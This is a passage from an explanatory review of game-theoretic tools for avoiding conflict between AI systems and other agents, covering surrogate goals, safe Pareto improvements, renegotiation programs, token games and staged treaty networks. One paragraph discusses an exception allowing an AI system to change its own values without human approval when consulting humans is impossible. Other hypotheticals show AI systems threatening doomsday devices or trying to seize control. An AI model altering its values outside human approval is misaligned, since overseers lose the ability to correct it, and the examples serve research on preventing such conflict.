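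If the program yields, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1, as before. If it refuses, both defect and Row burns the money, so Row gets 0.1 and Column gets 2, instead of the 0 each would have got from destruction. If the program yields nine times in ten, the new threat raises Row's average from 3.6 to 3.61 and Column's from 0.9 to 1.1, so Row prefers the new threat. The surrogate goal makes failed threats much less harmful, although the extortion continues.

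Carrying out the new threat has to cost Row almost as much as carrying out the old one. If burning the money cost Row nothing, Row would get 2 after a refusal, the same as if it had never made a threat, so it would threaten any program that might yield. If burning the money costs Row 1.9, Row gains from the new threat only against programs that yield at least 49 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent needed for the original threat.

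Row must also believe that the program responds to both threats in the same way. If Row suspects that the program will ignore threats to burn money, Row will go back to threatening destruction. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, suggests in its research agenda that the target can compensate for this doubt by yielding to surrogate threats that take somewhat fewer resources to carry out. This gives the threatener a reason to use them despite the doubt.

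### Simulated wars and renegotiation

Agents can also keep their original goals and change what follows a failed negotiation. They make the same demands as before, and if the demands clash, they simulate a war and honour its result.

For example, suppose a territory is worth 100, one state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and fighting would do 30 worth of damage to each side. The stronger state expects 30 from war and the weaker expects 10. If they instead hold a lottery that gives the stronger state the same 60 per cent chance of the territory, they avoid the damage and expect 60 and 40.

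The states have to commit to the lottery's result beforehand, because a weaker state that loses it gets nothing, while a real war would still be worth 10 to that state on average. They must also agree on the odds, or on a simulation that both trust, which is difficult if each thinks it would win the war.

A renegotiation program is a more general version. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives each player a default program and wraps it in the following procedure.

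1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, play the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, play the default.

In the Scheduling Game, two people want to meet but prefer different times. They get 3 and 1 if both choose the first slot, 1 and 3 if both choose the second, and 1 each if both choose the third. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and get nothing. Each person might submit a program that always chooses that person's preferred slot, believing the other program will probably choose it too. If both programs also renegotiate, they can replace the failed meeting with a meeting in the third slot.

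The substitute may itself be unpleasant. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AI systems bargaining over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still clash, but then both try to seize control without using the device. This conflict is better for both than setting off the device.

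### Three reasons to refuse

If every agent adopts a safe Pareto improvement and keeps its original strategy, no agent ends up worse off. But each agent has to decide whether to take part before it knows what the others will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies three dangers.

The first is that the other participants will bargain harder because failure has become less harmful. The improvement is safe only if their demands stay the same. In the earlier division game, two agents each demand 60 or 40 out of 100, and war gives each of them −100. Suppose they replace war with a fair coin toss that decides whose demand of 60 to meet. A clash now gives each agent 50 on average, so both demand 60, which is better whatever the other does. An agent whose opponent would have yielded for fear of war used to get 60, so it loses 10 on average.

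An agent can guard against this by taking part only with others who keep their demands unchanged. It could still face the second danger, that others will opt out and bargain harder against it. They might take its interest in avoiding conflict as a sign that it will give way.

The third danger is that the agents will insist on different improvements. Two states that both want to replace a war with a lottery may still disagree about the odds, which brings back the problem they were trying to avoid.

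Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be a program equilibrium if the default gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. In the Demand Game, each country submits a program that follows the new instructions if the other country's program does, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. But Oesterheld has since pointed out that even if a safe Pareto improvement beats the default, that doesn't show an agent should choose it over a quite different strategy, such as committing to an aggressive demand.

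### A guaranteed minimum

DiGiovanni and colleagues address all three dangers. They assume that each player has beliefs, possibly wrong, about which programs the others might submit, and chooses the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. Their main theorem gives conditions under which such players will choose programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is roughly what it would get by conceding completely.

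In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are (3, 3), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Each driver's minimum payoff among these is 1, which they get by swerving while the other goes straight. The minimum is also 1 for each person in the Scheduling Game.

To reach this minimum without first agreeing on a single improvement, the programs offer sets of acceptable outcomes.

1. Each program works out how the two defaults would clash.
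2. It names all the outcomes it would accept instead. This set can depend on the other program.
3. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance selects an outcome from the overlap that they cannot improve on for both.
4. If they don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

Suppose the defaults in the Scheduling Game don't produce a meeting. The first person's program can accept every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1 and the first person at least 1. The second person's program can accept every outcome that gives the first person exactly 1 and the second person at least 1. The only outcome in both sets gives each person 1, so they meet in the third slot.

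Neither person encourages stubbornness by making this offer, because the other gets no more from it than from conceding. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair bargains relied on the same idea. The first person's program can also keep accepting the first slot, which is worth 3 to that person, in case the other program agrees to it.

The sets have to be conditional because an extra offer can leave the first person worse off. Some opponents would have agreed to an outcome worth more than 1 to the first person. If the program offered the minimum to these opponents too, the selection rule might select the minimum instead.

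The players still need to use the same selection rule, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to disagree about which rule to use, because the programs can change their sets to produce any outcome of one rule under another.

The theorem shows only that adding these offers never lowers a player's expected payoff, so we must also assume that players prefer to make more offers when doing so doesn't hurt them. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation doesn't guarantee players more than the minimum.

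The value of the minimum depends on the game. If two states are dividing 100 and either might end up with all of it, the minimum for each is 0. That is much better than a war worth −100, but either state could still lose everything it was bargaining over.

### What the guarantee assumes

In the model, all players submit their programs at the same time, so nobody can announce a commitment first and influence what the others choose. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but says it needs to check this more carefully.

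The players must also be certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. They have reason to believe this because an agent can restrict its fallback offer to opponents who don't bargain harder against participants in renegotiation. An opponent who did so would lose the offer, which was its reason for bargaining harder.

The Center raises two objections to its own argument. First, an opponent may set its demands using only crude information, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements, because it fears that looking more closely would make it exploitable. Second, the published procedure makes its fallback offer to any program that renegotiates in this way, so a program risks little by being aggressive. Making the offer conditional seems to solve the second problem, but the Center has not yet confirmed this formally.

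Finally, as in a logical handshake, each agent has to verify what the other would have done in a counterfactual branch. If Column agrees to replace war with a lottery, it needs to know that Row would have made the same demand had Column refused. Surrogate goals might require less verification, because if Row hands all its bargaining to a system with a surrogate goal, Column may only need to verify that the system's goal has changed. The Center lists this as an open question.

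### Whose demands count as unchanged?

Even if the improvement itself doesn't change demands, an agent may choose a higher demand because it expects conflict to do less harm, much as an insured driver may take less care. Others will then refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two standards they might apply.

An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. The other side then cannot worsen its bargaining position by taking part. Foreknowledge independence is stricter, requiring the agent to make the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

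In the Center's example, an agent demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side participates, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known the other side would refuse. The agent meets the first standard but not the second.

The division game shows how this can happen. Suppose nine in ten opponents settle clashes by a coin toss worth 50 to each side, and the tenth, a non-participant, goes to war. Each opponent demands 60 one time in ten and otherwise demands 40. An agent that must choose its demand without knowing which kind of opponent it faces averages 57.5 by demanding 60 and 49 by demanding 40, so it demands 60 from everyone. If it knew it faced a non-participant, it would expect only 44 from demanding 60 and would demand 40 instead. It now goes to war with a tenth of the non-participants, when it would otherwise have fought none.

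Participation independence allows this because the agent treats both kinds of opponent alike. The Center says the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, but the requirement would keep an agent's preparations for peace from causing extra wars with opponents who opt out.

The stricter standard also affects the timing of surrogate goals. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand still has something to lose from threats, because it cares about the surrogate. If it adopts the goal after making its demands, it sets those demands knowing that threats won't harm anything it values at that point.

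Developers could also accidentally prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center's example is a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting a human is impossible. But the system would then have to judge for itself whether the exception applied, a risk the original rule avoided.

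### Promises that can be checked afterwards

A change to a representative's goals is hard to verify, especially if the representative is a person or the parties make their own decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) therefore studies commitments whose violation others can detect by watching what happens. A court could enforce such a commitment, or an agent could keep it to protect its reputation.

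One method is a token game, in which the players write their choices on paper and reveal them together. The choices have no effect in themselves, but the players have agreed in advance what they will do in the real game after each combination. If what they agreed involves chance, they use a public random draw that everybody can check.

In one example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim all of it or only the disputed part, and can either announce its claim or send its navy. Claiming all of it is strictly dominated because it would cause international outrage, so the remaining game is another version of Chicken. If both countries announce their claims, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10.

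The token game replaces each payoff v with 0.6v + 2. If both countries use announcements, each now gets 3.2. If one uses its navy and the other an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 2. To produce these payoffs, the countries sometimes have one claim the whole seaway with its navy while the other claims all of it by announcement, which gives them 8 and −1 respectively. Neither country would normally claim the whole seaway, but this outcome has the highest total payoff in the game.

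By the same formula, two token navies should give each country −4, which the countries can arrange by tossing a coin to choose between two announcements and a real clash. The paper's table lists −5.5 instead, which would make the match between the two games inexact.

War is therefore still possible, though less likely. In the Demand Game, the countries could make a clash harmless because their representatives continued to treat it as a war. Here the countries play for themselves, so a promise that outsiders can check has to leave some of the harm in place. If a clash were harmless, the countries would send their token navies more often.

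Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider disarmament, in which players give up actions. They show that deciding whether any disarmament is a safe improvement is NP-complete. For token games that allow lotteries, the same question can be answered quickly. In a third setting, the players can credibly reveal how they would have played and agree on what to do instead. A safe improvement then exists whenever an inefficient outcome remains after the players remove dominated actions.

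### Selling the risk of a crash

Token games don't help in the Chicken game used here, even if the drivers can pay each other. When both swerve, their total payoff of 6 is the highest possible, so neither can gain there unless the other loses. A token game that makes neither driver worse off must therefore keep each driver's payoff there at 3. Stretching the other payoffs away from 3 would reduce those below 3, and drawing them towards 3 would reduce the payoff of 4, so the token game has to leave every payoff unchanged.

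Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this problem by adding an outside bettor. The drivers play Chicken with tokens but always swerve in reality, which gives them 6 to share. They then make payments that leave each driver with what the token outcome would have given, and they owe the rest to the bettor.

| Token outcome | Drivers' payoffs | Owed to the bettor |
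|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 0 |
| One goes straight | 4, 1 | 1 |
| Both go straight | 0, 0 | 6 |

The drivers sell this claim before they play. If the bettor expects each to go straight half the time, the claim is worth 2 on average. If the bettor pays that much, each driver gets 1 in advance, which raises each driver's average payoff from 2 to 3, and nobody crashes. Whatever the drivers expect from each other, each receives the 1 and then plays for the same payoffs as before.

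The scheme needs some safeguards. The drivers must not make other commitments before the sale, because doing so could raise the price by making a token crash more likely. The bettor must have no influence over how the drivers play. The price must stay secret until afterwards, since it might reveal what the bettor expects. The drivers must also be able to pay, because if both tokens say "straight", each driver has to hand over everything gained from swerving.

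### Experiments and planned tests

To find out how often safe improvements are available, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, they tested whether various methods offered a safe improvement and calculated how much the best one would add to the players' total payoff.

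Token games with payments produced improvements far more often than token games alone, and the gains were larger. Token games in which players could promise to burn money also did better than the earlier methods. Burning money can help because it lets the players improve one player's payoff while keeping the other's at its original level. The results also depended on how much irrational play the researchers ruled out. When they removed every action that did worse than some random mixture of others, the share of games with a safe improvement rose by 11.3 to 53.4 per cent, depending on the method.

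The methods that offered more improvements could also make it harder for the players to agree on which one to use. Payments tended to have this effect because they let the players shift gains between themselves. Changing the representatives' goals tended to produce easier choices.

These experiments count opportunities in random games, which may not resemble real disputes. They also assume that players would treat a token game like the original, so they provide no evidence that players would do so.

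The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether language models recommend irreversible commitments that rule out safe improvements, whether they suggest such improvements when these would clearly help, and whether they can recognise one after reading a definition. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. The Center's anecdotal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with plenty of background material. It also questions how well results from today's models will carry over to later ones.

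## Excluding bad outcomes one stage at a time

A safe Pareto improvement leaves the agents' demands unchanged and makes a clash less harmful. Agents could instead rule out the most harmful outcomes first and then bargain over the rest. The pseudonymous writer StrivingForLegibility proposes this in a series of forum posts. *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (2024) explains how agents that can read each other's code can make their behaviour in one game depend on how they would behave in another. Later posts use this ability to build up agreements in stages.

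### Why work in stages?

The joint policy space is usually too large to search. Suppose Row and Column play the destruction game twice and see the first result before the second round. A policy specifies one action for the first round and, for each of the nine possible results, one action for the second, so each player has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies. That makes about 3.5 billion joint policies, and adding a third round makes more than 10⁸⁶.

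The players can still be sure that the best joint policy doesn't lead to destruction, because a round in which either player chooses Destroy gives both players 0, and any other round gives each at least 1. If both give up Destroy, the first round has only four possible results. Each player then has 32 policies for the two-round game, which leaves 1,024 joint policies to consider.

Giving up Destroy together is a joint commitment. It leaves open what the players will do with their remaining options, but it changes the baseline, since any further agreement must now improve on what each would get without Destroy. That agreement can narrow the options again and set another baseline.

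Agents don't need stages if they can predict each other accurately, rank joint policies the same way, find the best one and all prefer it to no deal. They can then carry it out through a logical handshake, and the series recommends that programs check for this possibility early. The stages are for agents who can predict each other but don't meet all the other conditions.

This reasoning has a gap, however, because the best joint policy might still threaten destruction even though it never leads to it. For example, Row could commit to playing Destroy unless Column cooperates, and both could then cooperate. Banning destructive outcomes would leave both this threat and Row's extortionate one in place, while banning Destroy in every branch removes them.

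### A negotiation that nobody holds

The programs could agree on such a ban through a counterfactual mechanism. This is a negotiation, vote or market that agents only simulate, but whose result they act on. In a simulated vote, each program works out how all of them would vote and then does what the winning option requires. Mechanisms can also build on one another. For example, the programs might first act as if certain property rights existed, and then as if there were a market in that property.

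Blockchains already support something similar, called a state channel. Two parties deposit money with a smart contract and deal with each other privately by exchanging signed messages. If they disagree about the result, either can submit the messages to the contract, which pays out accordingly. A false claim would fail, so neither party has a reason to make one, and the contract seldom has to settle a dispute.

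One of the posts illustrates a simulated negotiation with a short story about Alice and Bob, who come from different civilisations that cannot communicate. Each writes a program, AliceBot or BobBot, to play a game for them. Each program has an implementer, which will actually act, and a negotiator, a simulated copy that bargains. The negotiation goes as follows.

1. AliceBot's implementer simulates a negotiation between the two negotiators and gives both of them the relevant information.
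2. AliceBot's negotiator offers to discuss a joint commitment and states what its implementer will check before honouring one.
3. BobBot's negotiator replies with three conditions. AliceBot's implementer must have supplied all the material information, it must be going to do its part, and the commitment must be fair by Bob's standard.
4. The negotiators look for a joint commitment that meets both sides' conditions. They score joint policies by their designers' views of what is best for everyone, which brings them closer to agreement than comparing selfish payoffs would.
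5. The simulation ends and returns the commitment.
6. Each implementer checks the conditions. They all hold, so each does its part of a joint policy within the commitment.

BobBot's negotiator cannot be sure that it has received accurate information. It can bargain anyway, because its first condition cancels the deal if the information was incomplete.

Two negotiators who only simulate their talks can't divide the search for a good joint policy between them, as they could if they exchanged messages. Each has to repeat the whole calculation alone, so they can search only as much as the weaker computer can handle. If one can examine a million joint policies and the other two million, they are limited to one million instead of three.

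### The price of two fairness standards

Alice's standard of fairness for dividing $100 would give each of them $50, while Bob's would give Alice $48. AliceBot's conditions limit Bob's gain to whatever limit he places on Alice's. If BobBot had allowed Alice $50, Bob could have had $50 too. Instead, each gets $47.98, the $48 that Bob's standard allows Alice minus a small penalty.

The penalty gives each side a reason to adopt the other's standard. Alice would get 2 cents more by accepting Bob's, and Bob would get $2.02 more by accepting Alice's. In the story, the deal is 96 per cent efficient and creates about $960 million, so the disagreement wastes roughly $40 million.

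Random refusal also discourages unfair offers, but it does so by risking a complete breakdown. If the same cap applied to other offers, the average payoffs, ignoring the small penalties, would compare as follows.

| Bob's offer to Alice | Alice and Bob under random refusal | Alice and Bob under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 46.2, 50 | 48, 48 |
| 40 | 33.3, 50 | 40, 40 |
| 20 | 12.5, 50 | 20, 20 |

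The cap is better for Alice at every offer and carries no risk of war. It also makes an even split Bob's best offer, which random refusal does only with an extra margin. But the cap wastes more in total when the standards are far apart, and it works only if BobBot accepts it. If BobBot insists on keeping 52, AliceBot must again decide whether to refuse.

The cap is also hard to reconcile with the idea of improving on each agreement at the next stage. After the deal, about $4 of every $100 remains unused, and both sides would gain by dividing it. If they later split it evenly, each ends up with $50, and Bob has lost nothing by using a standard that favours him. Some penalties therefore have to remain in place through later negotiations, even when removing them would benefit everyone by then. In the story, the penalty remains because the programs accept the loss without trying to recover it.

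### If the programs simulate different negotiations

Bob didn't design BobBot with Alice's negotiation in mind, so BobBot first simulates a different negotiation. The copy of AliceBot in that simulation can tell that its implementer will ignore the result, so it stops with an error message instead of making promises its implementer wouldn't keep. BobBot then analyses AliceBot's code, finds out which negotiation will determine AliceBot's behaviour, and joins that one.

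This works because only BobBot switches negotiations. If AliceBot had the same fallback, each might switch to the other's negotiation, and they would again be in different negotiations. A rule such as "use the negotiation with the shorter description" would solve this, but only if both programs contained it.

The designers might also want different negotiation procedures. Suppose each designer's procedure gives that designer 52 out of 100 and the other 48. Each designer then prefers that the other's program switch, which is another version of Chicken, with no deal as the crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues avoid such a conflict over their selection rule and compare the remaining problem to choosing a shared programming language. The story contains no comparable argument about negotiation procedures. It shows how two particular programs could find each other, but not that programs in general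 would.

### Building treaties on treaties

The series extends the method from a single negotiation to a network of them. Two states might first ban the worst weapons, much as the Geneva Conventions prohibit some conduct even in war. With those weapons gone, they might find a peace treaty attractive, and once at peace, they can negotiate over trade. The peace treaty restricts what both may do without specifying how they will trade.

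Each state can make the later talks conditional on the earlier ones. For example, selling iron to raiders who will turn it into weapons and attack the seller would be self-defeating, so the seller might first require a commitment to peace. A state can also offer better trade terms to those who accepted a fair peace. The series recommends such leverage over random refusal in peace talks, though it would still have agents always refuse morally unacceptable peace terms.

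The series recommends providing several routes to peace, because a network with only one solution to each requirement would be fragile. Prerequisites then take the form "all of these, each satisfied in one of several ways". Logicians call this conjunctive normal form, and any combination of requirements can be written in it. Suppose trade requires disarmament and inspection, and each method of achieving either has a 70 per cent chance of being acceptable to both sides. Trade goes ahead 49 per cent of the time with one method for each requirement, and about 83 per cent of the time with two independent methods for each.

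Web browsers use a similar arrangement to set up a secure connection. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one or closes the connection. Either side can add new methods and drop those that are no longer safe. Dropping them matters because any method left on the list might be used. With treaties, the choice can also cause a dispute, since one state may prefer mutual disarmament and the other a neutral inspector.

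Prerequisites must not form a loop. If Alice won't discuss A until B is settled and won't discuss B until A is settled, she will discuss neither. Conditional commitments can form a loop, because programs can settle "I will if you will" by proof or simulation. The series therefore allows information to flow in loops between simulated games, but advises against loops in the order of negotiations.

### Active shields

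The engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, which are automatic defences that detect an attack, assess it and respond. They are a possible route to peace that doesn't depend on promises. His example is a space-based system that fires only at very large groups of missiles, so that nobody can use it to attack a country or blockade space. It could also be unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, which would make it neutral between them.

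All parties could inspect the design, and shutting the system down could require several of them to sign. According to the series, deploying such a system would feel risky, though perhaps less so than a nuclear arms race. Once the shield had made a first strike less useful, the parties might agree to dismantle their first-strike weapons.

An imperfect shield can prevent extortion in the destruction game. Suppose the shield stops an attempt to destroy with probability s, and a stopped attacker counts as having defected. If Column defies Row's threat by defecting, its expected payoff is 2s, compared with 1 if it yields. The threat therefore fails if the shield works more than half the time. But a shield that stopped only Column's attempts would leave Row's threat intact and take away Column's.

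### Who sets the baseline?

The network doesn't help if one side prefers things as they are. A player that expects a payoff of 4 from threatening destruction will reject a ban that leads to mutual cooperation, where it would get only 3. If Row insists on at least 4 and Column on at least 2, no outcome satisfies both. The proposal therefore depends on a baseline free of threats.

One candidate for the baseline, from the discussion of the posts, is the outcome the programs would reach if they couldn't read each other's code. In the destruction game, both would presumably defect, so the baseline is 2 each. Column could write a program whose implementer rejects any agreement that gives Column less than 2. Threats made in the simulated negotiation would then be pointless, because the negotiator couldn't give in to them. This rule limits what Column agrees to, but it can't stop Row from destroying,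 so Column's security level is still 0.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that supports the same baseline. He compares an agent to a rock that always defects. Nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, since it cannot respond, and an agent that does worse than a rock could behave like one instead. The post objects that an extortioner might destroy rocks anyway, to show its other victims that imitating a rock won't protect them.

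Whether the extortioner would gain depends on how many rocks there are. As with any threat of certain destruction in this game, fewer than half of its opponents must defy it. If destruction gives it −100, as in the post, the limit falls to 1/52, or about 1.9 per cent. A small share of stubborn opponents could therefore stop extortion from benefiting the extortioner when destruction is terrible for it too, but no argument of this kind rules out extortion in every population.

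Later stages can sometimes give a player with a threatening baseline a reason to accept a ban. If trade is worth more than 1 to Row and is available only after the ban, Row does better to accept the ban, cooperate and trade. Row has to consider the ban and the trade together, because the ban alone looks like a loss. But Row might extend its threat to demand the trade as well. Column can prevent that only by committing not to trade under threat, so it still needs some way to resist extortion.

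DiGiovanni and colleagues guarantee a minimum payoff without requiring agreement on a threat-free baseline. In the destruction game, that minimum is only 1, the same payoff a victim of extortion gets. Their theorem therefore excludes mutual destruction between players who meet its assumptions, but not extortion.

The proof also requires that if the players add options at least as good for both as the current choice, the rule for selecting an outcome does not then choose something worse for either. This condition matters for any attempt to improve agreements step by step. Even when it holds and the players renegotiate repeatedly, their beliefs can keep them at the minimum in games where their interests partly conflict.

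### Accepting a ban without knowing what follows

Working in stages lets players agree on a ban before settling everything that will happen afterwards. A player can safely accept one if its security level after the ban is at least as high as its baseline. The destruction game meets this condition when the baseline is mutual defection. Without Destroy, each player can guarantee itself 2, so neither can lose by accepting the ban, however badly later negotiations go.

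Chicken doesn't pass this test. Suppose the drivers' baseline is the average of 2 that each gets when they choose independently. If they agree only to exclude the crash, they might still end up with (4, 1) or (1, 4), and the driver who swerves would get less than 2. They need to agree on how to choose among the remaining outcomes at the same time as they exclude the crash, for example by using the shared coin that gives each of them an average of 2.5.

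A ban can even leave both sides worse off. In the earlier division game, the prospect of war discouraged greedy demands. Banning the worst weapons raises the payoff of war from −100 to 0, but war then becomes nine times as frequent, and each agent's average payoff falls from about 49.3 to 48.

But if both agents underestimate how often the other will demand 60 and make greedy demands themselves, the ban saves each of them 100. An early ban on weapons is therefore partly insurance against bargaining mistakes. The agents could avoid the extra wars by making the ban conditional on a peace agreement, but they would then have to settle both at once.

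### Does the order change the division?

The order of the stages matters in the destruction game. If the players ban Destroy first, the baseline is 2 each, and they can then move to mutual cooperation. If they divide the gains first, while Row can still threaten, they may settle on (4, 1), and Row then has no reason to accept the ban.

Order can matter even without threats. Suppose two states, Row and Column, first divide 4 units of water. Each unit is worth 1 to Column and one half to Row. They then negotiate a trade deal that raises their combined payoff to 10, which they can divide however they like. At each stage they use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains.

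Row and Column first agree that each state gets 2 units of water, worth a total of 1 to Row and 2 to Column. The trade deal then adds 7, which they split equally, so Row ends up with 4.5 and Column with 5.5. If they had settled everything at once, each would have received 5. Column therefore wants to discuss water first and Row doesn't, so they now have the order of the talks to bargain over too.

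In *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, Kalai (1977) studied rules that avoid this problem. He required that settling a smaller problem first, then using the result as the baseline for the larger one, lead to the same outcome as settling the larger problem directly. Together with some other conditions, this requirement leads to proportional solutions, which divide the gains in a fixed ratio. In the example, dividing the gains equally gives each state 4/3 from the water and 11/3 from the trade deal, for a total of 5.

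The drawback of such rules is that they have to compare one agent's gains with another's. Measuring Column's payoffs in different units would change the division under a rule of equal gains, but not under the Nash solution. The choice of rule also depends on how strong a requirement we place on the stages. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* shows that a weaker version of Kalai's requirement, combined with other standard conditions, leads to maximising the sum of the payoffs while leaving nobody below the baseline.

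Kalai's theorem is about stages that add possibilities, so it doesn't directly cover the forum proposal's ban on Destroy, which removes them. It does apply to the later stages, when each agreement becomes the baseline for a larger one. More stages can also help. In Ishii's example, players reached much better outcomes by giving up options in turn. But the network proposal has no theorem showing when more stages will help.

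### Giving up a penalty too soon

A ban on Destroy may remove a penalty that the players will need later. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 40 per cent of breaches and gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and the players could deter cheating only by sometimes playing Destroy after a reported breach. If they have already banned Destroy, a cheater expects 3.2 and an honest player 2.95, so the agreement to cooperate fails.

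The players could replace the bomb with deposits that both lose whenever the monitor reports a breach. With a deposit of d, an honest player loses 0.05d on average and a cheater loses 0.4d, so any deposit above about 0.71 deters cheating. Honest players then average about 2.91, the same as with the bomb. The players should make the deposits a prerequisite for the ban, because a player who plans to cheat has no reason to agree to them afterwards.

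The players could also allow themselves to reverse the ban, but if either can do so alone, Row can threaten to leave the agreement and destroy. If both must consent, a player who benefits from weak enforcement can block the change. An active shield controlled by two parties' signatures has the same problem. If one signature is enough to switch it off, an attacker can do so before striking. If both are required, either party can keep a faulty shield running.

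## Which tool suits which kind of game

A ban on Destroy helps players with a reliable monitor, but it can ruin an agreement between players whose monitor often misses breaches. A coin toss settles Chicken but doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Random refusal is reasonable when players are bargaining over money, but not when they are bargaining over a city.

### Features that decide the choice

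The easiest case is when the players have nothing left to bargain over. They can go straight to a handshake if they can predict each other and find a joint policy that they all rank as best for the group and prefer to the baseline. StrivingForLegibility's networks of simulated negotiations are supposed to need only accurate prediction, but they also need an outcome that everyone prefers to the baseline.

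If the players want different outcomes, it matters whether they can pay each other and whether they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, draw lots or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia dons apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates for the Spanish throne could in principle have agreed to reign in alternate years, but probably nobody proposed this, and it would have broken too many conventions to work.

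Some divisible things are also irreplaceable. For example, two states can split a province along any line, but random refusal would still put its people's lives at risk.

The choice of tool also depends on whether one side has a secret that affects which deals are acceptable, whether there are too many joint policies to search, and whether the opponent responds to incentives at all.

| Structure of the game | Tool | Why it fits | Where it fails |
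|---|---|---|---|
| All can find the same best joint policy and prefer it to the baseline | Direct handshake | Nobody has anything left to bargain over | The agents can't predict each other, or several policies tie for best |
| All gain from cooperating, but each gains more by cheating | Conditional commitment | A cheat no longer meets with cooperation | A program misjudges a willing partner |
| Each prefers a different equilibrium, and a clash hurts both | Shared random signal | Nobody gains by disobeying | Each expects to win without it |
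| The players can pay each other | Payments and a rule for dividing the total | They can choose the largest total, then share it | A player can't pay, or arms itself to get a larger share |
| They dispute shares of something replaceable | Random refusal or a limited debt | Unfair demands stop paying | The demander can turn to somebody else |
| A breakdown would destroy something irreplaceable | A joint ban or a cheaper substitute for conflict, with unfair terms made good in a later game | No step gambles with what they can't replace | One side profits from the danger |
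| One side has a secret that affects the deal | Conditional disclosure | Only a partner bound not to misuse the secret learns it | The secret leaks, or nobody can verify it |
| There are too many joint policies to search | Agreement in stages | Each ban leaves less to search | A ban removes a penalty they need later |
| Some opponents ignore incentives | Collateral, shields and mild penalties | They limit the loss when deterrence fails | The collateral is worth too little, or the shield fails |

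Most real disputes fit several rows. For example, two armed states with secret war plans and a contested border fit at least four. Using one tool may also require another to be in place already.

### Shared signals in Chicken

The shared coin gives each driver in Chicken 2.5 on average, and drivers who meet often can get the same by taking turns.

A device that tells each driver only his own instruction can do slightly better. Suppose it chooses with equal probability between three outcomes: both swerve, only Row goes straight, or only Column does. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so he obeys. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving gives him an average of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and going straight gives him (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so he has no reason to disobey. Each driver averages about 2.67. If the device told both to swerve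 more than a third of the time, a driver told to swerve would do better by going straight.

In a correlated equilibrium, a random device picks a joint action and sends each player its own part. No player can gain by disobeying, given what it can infer about the others' instructions from its own.

In Chicken, a handshake on mutual swerving gives each driver a payoff of 3. A signal alone cannot achieve this, because a driver who knows that the other will swerve gains 1 by going straight. The handshake removes this gain because each program swerves only after checking that the other will too.

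| Method | Average for each driver | Crashes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 2 | One in four | Nothing |
| Shared coin | 2.5 | None | A coin both can see |
| Private instructions | 2.67 | None | A device both trust |
| Handshake on swerving | 3 | None | Programs that can verify each other |

Whether a handshake improves on a traffic light depends on the payoffs. At a crossroads, suppose the driver who goes first gets 2, the one who waits gets 1, and both get nothing if they make the same choice. Drivers who choose independently average two thirds each in the equilibrium where both randomise. A traffic light gives them an average of 1.5 each, and a handshake cannot improve on this because no outcome has a total above 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, a traffic light doesn't help, because a player told to cooperate gains 1 by defecting whatever the other has been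 told. Only a handshake or some other binding commitment helps there.

A shared coin also fails if the drivers are too confident. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, a driver who expects to go straight while the other swerves will not see a coin toss as an improvement. A driver who rules out a crash and thinks he has a probability w of being the one who goes straight expects 1 + 3w without an agreement. This is more than the coin's 2.5 if w is above one half, and more than the handshake's 3 if w is above two thirds. Two drivers who each put their chances at 60 per cent would refuse the coin but accept the handshake. At 70 per cent they would refuse both, even though their chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

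Asking the drivers for their forecasts doesn't help much, because each has a reason to claim he was going to win. Safe Pareto improvements don't require these forecasts, since they help regardless of what the drivers expect.

### Dividing the gains when players can pay

Payments let players choose the joint policy with the largest total payoff and then decide how to share it. The cooperative-competitive value, discussed earlier as a rival to the ROSE value, is one way to calculate the shares. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates it with two hot-dog vendors who can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

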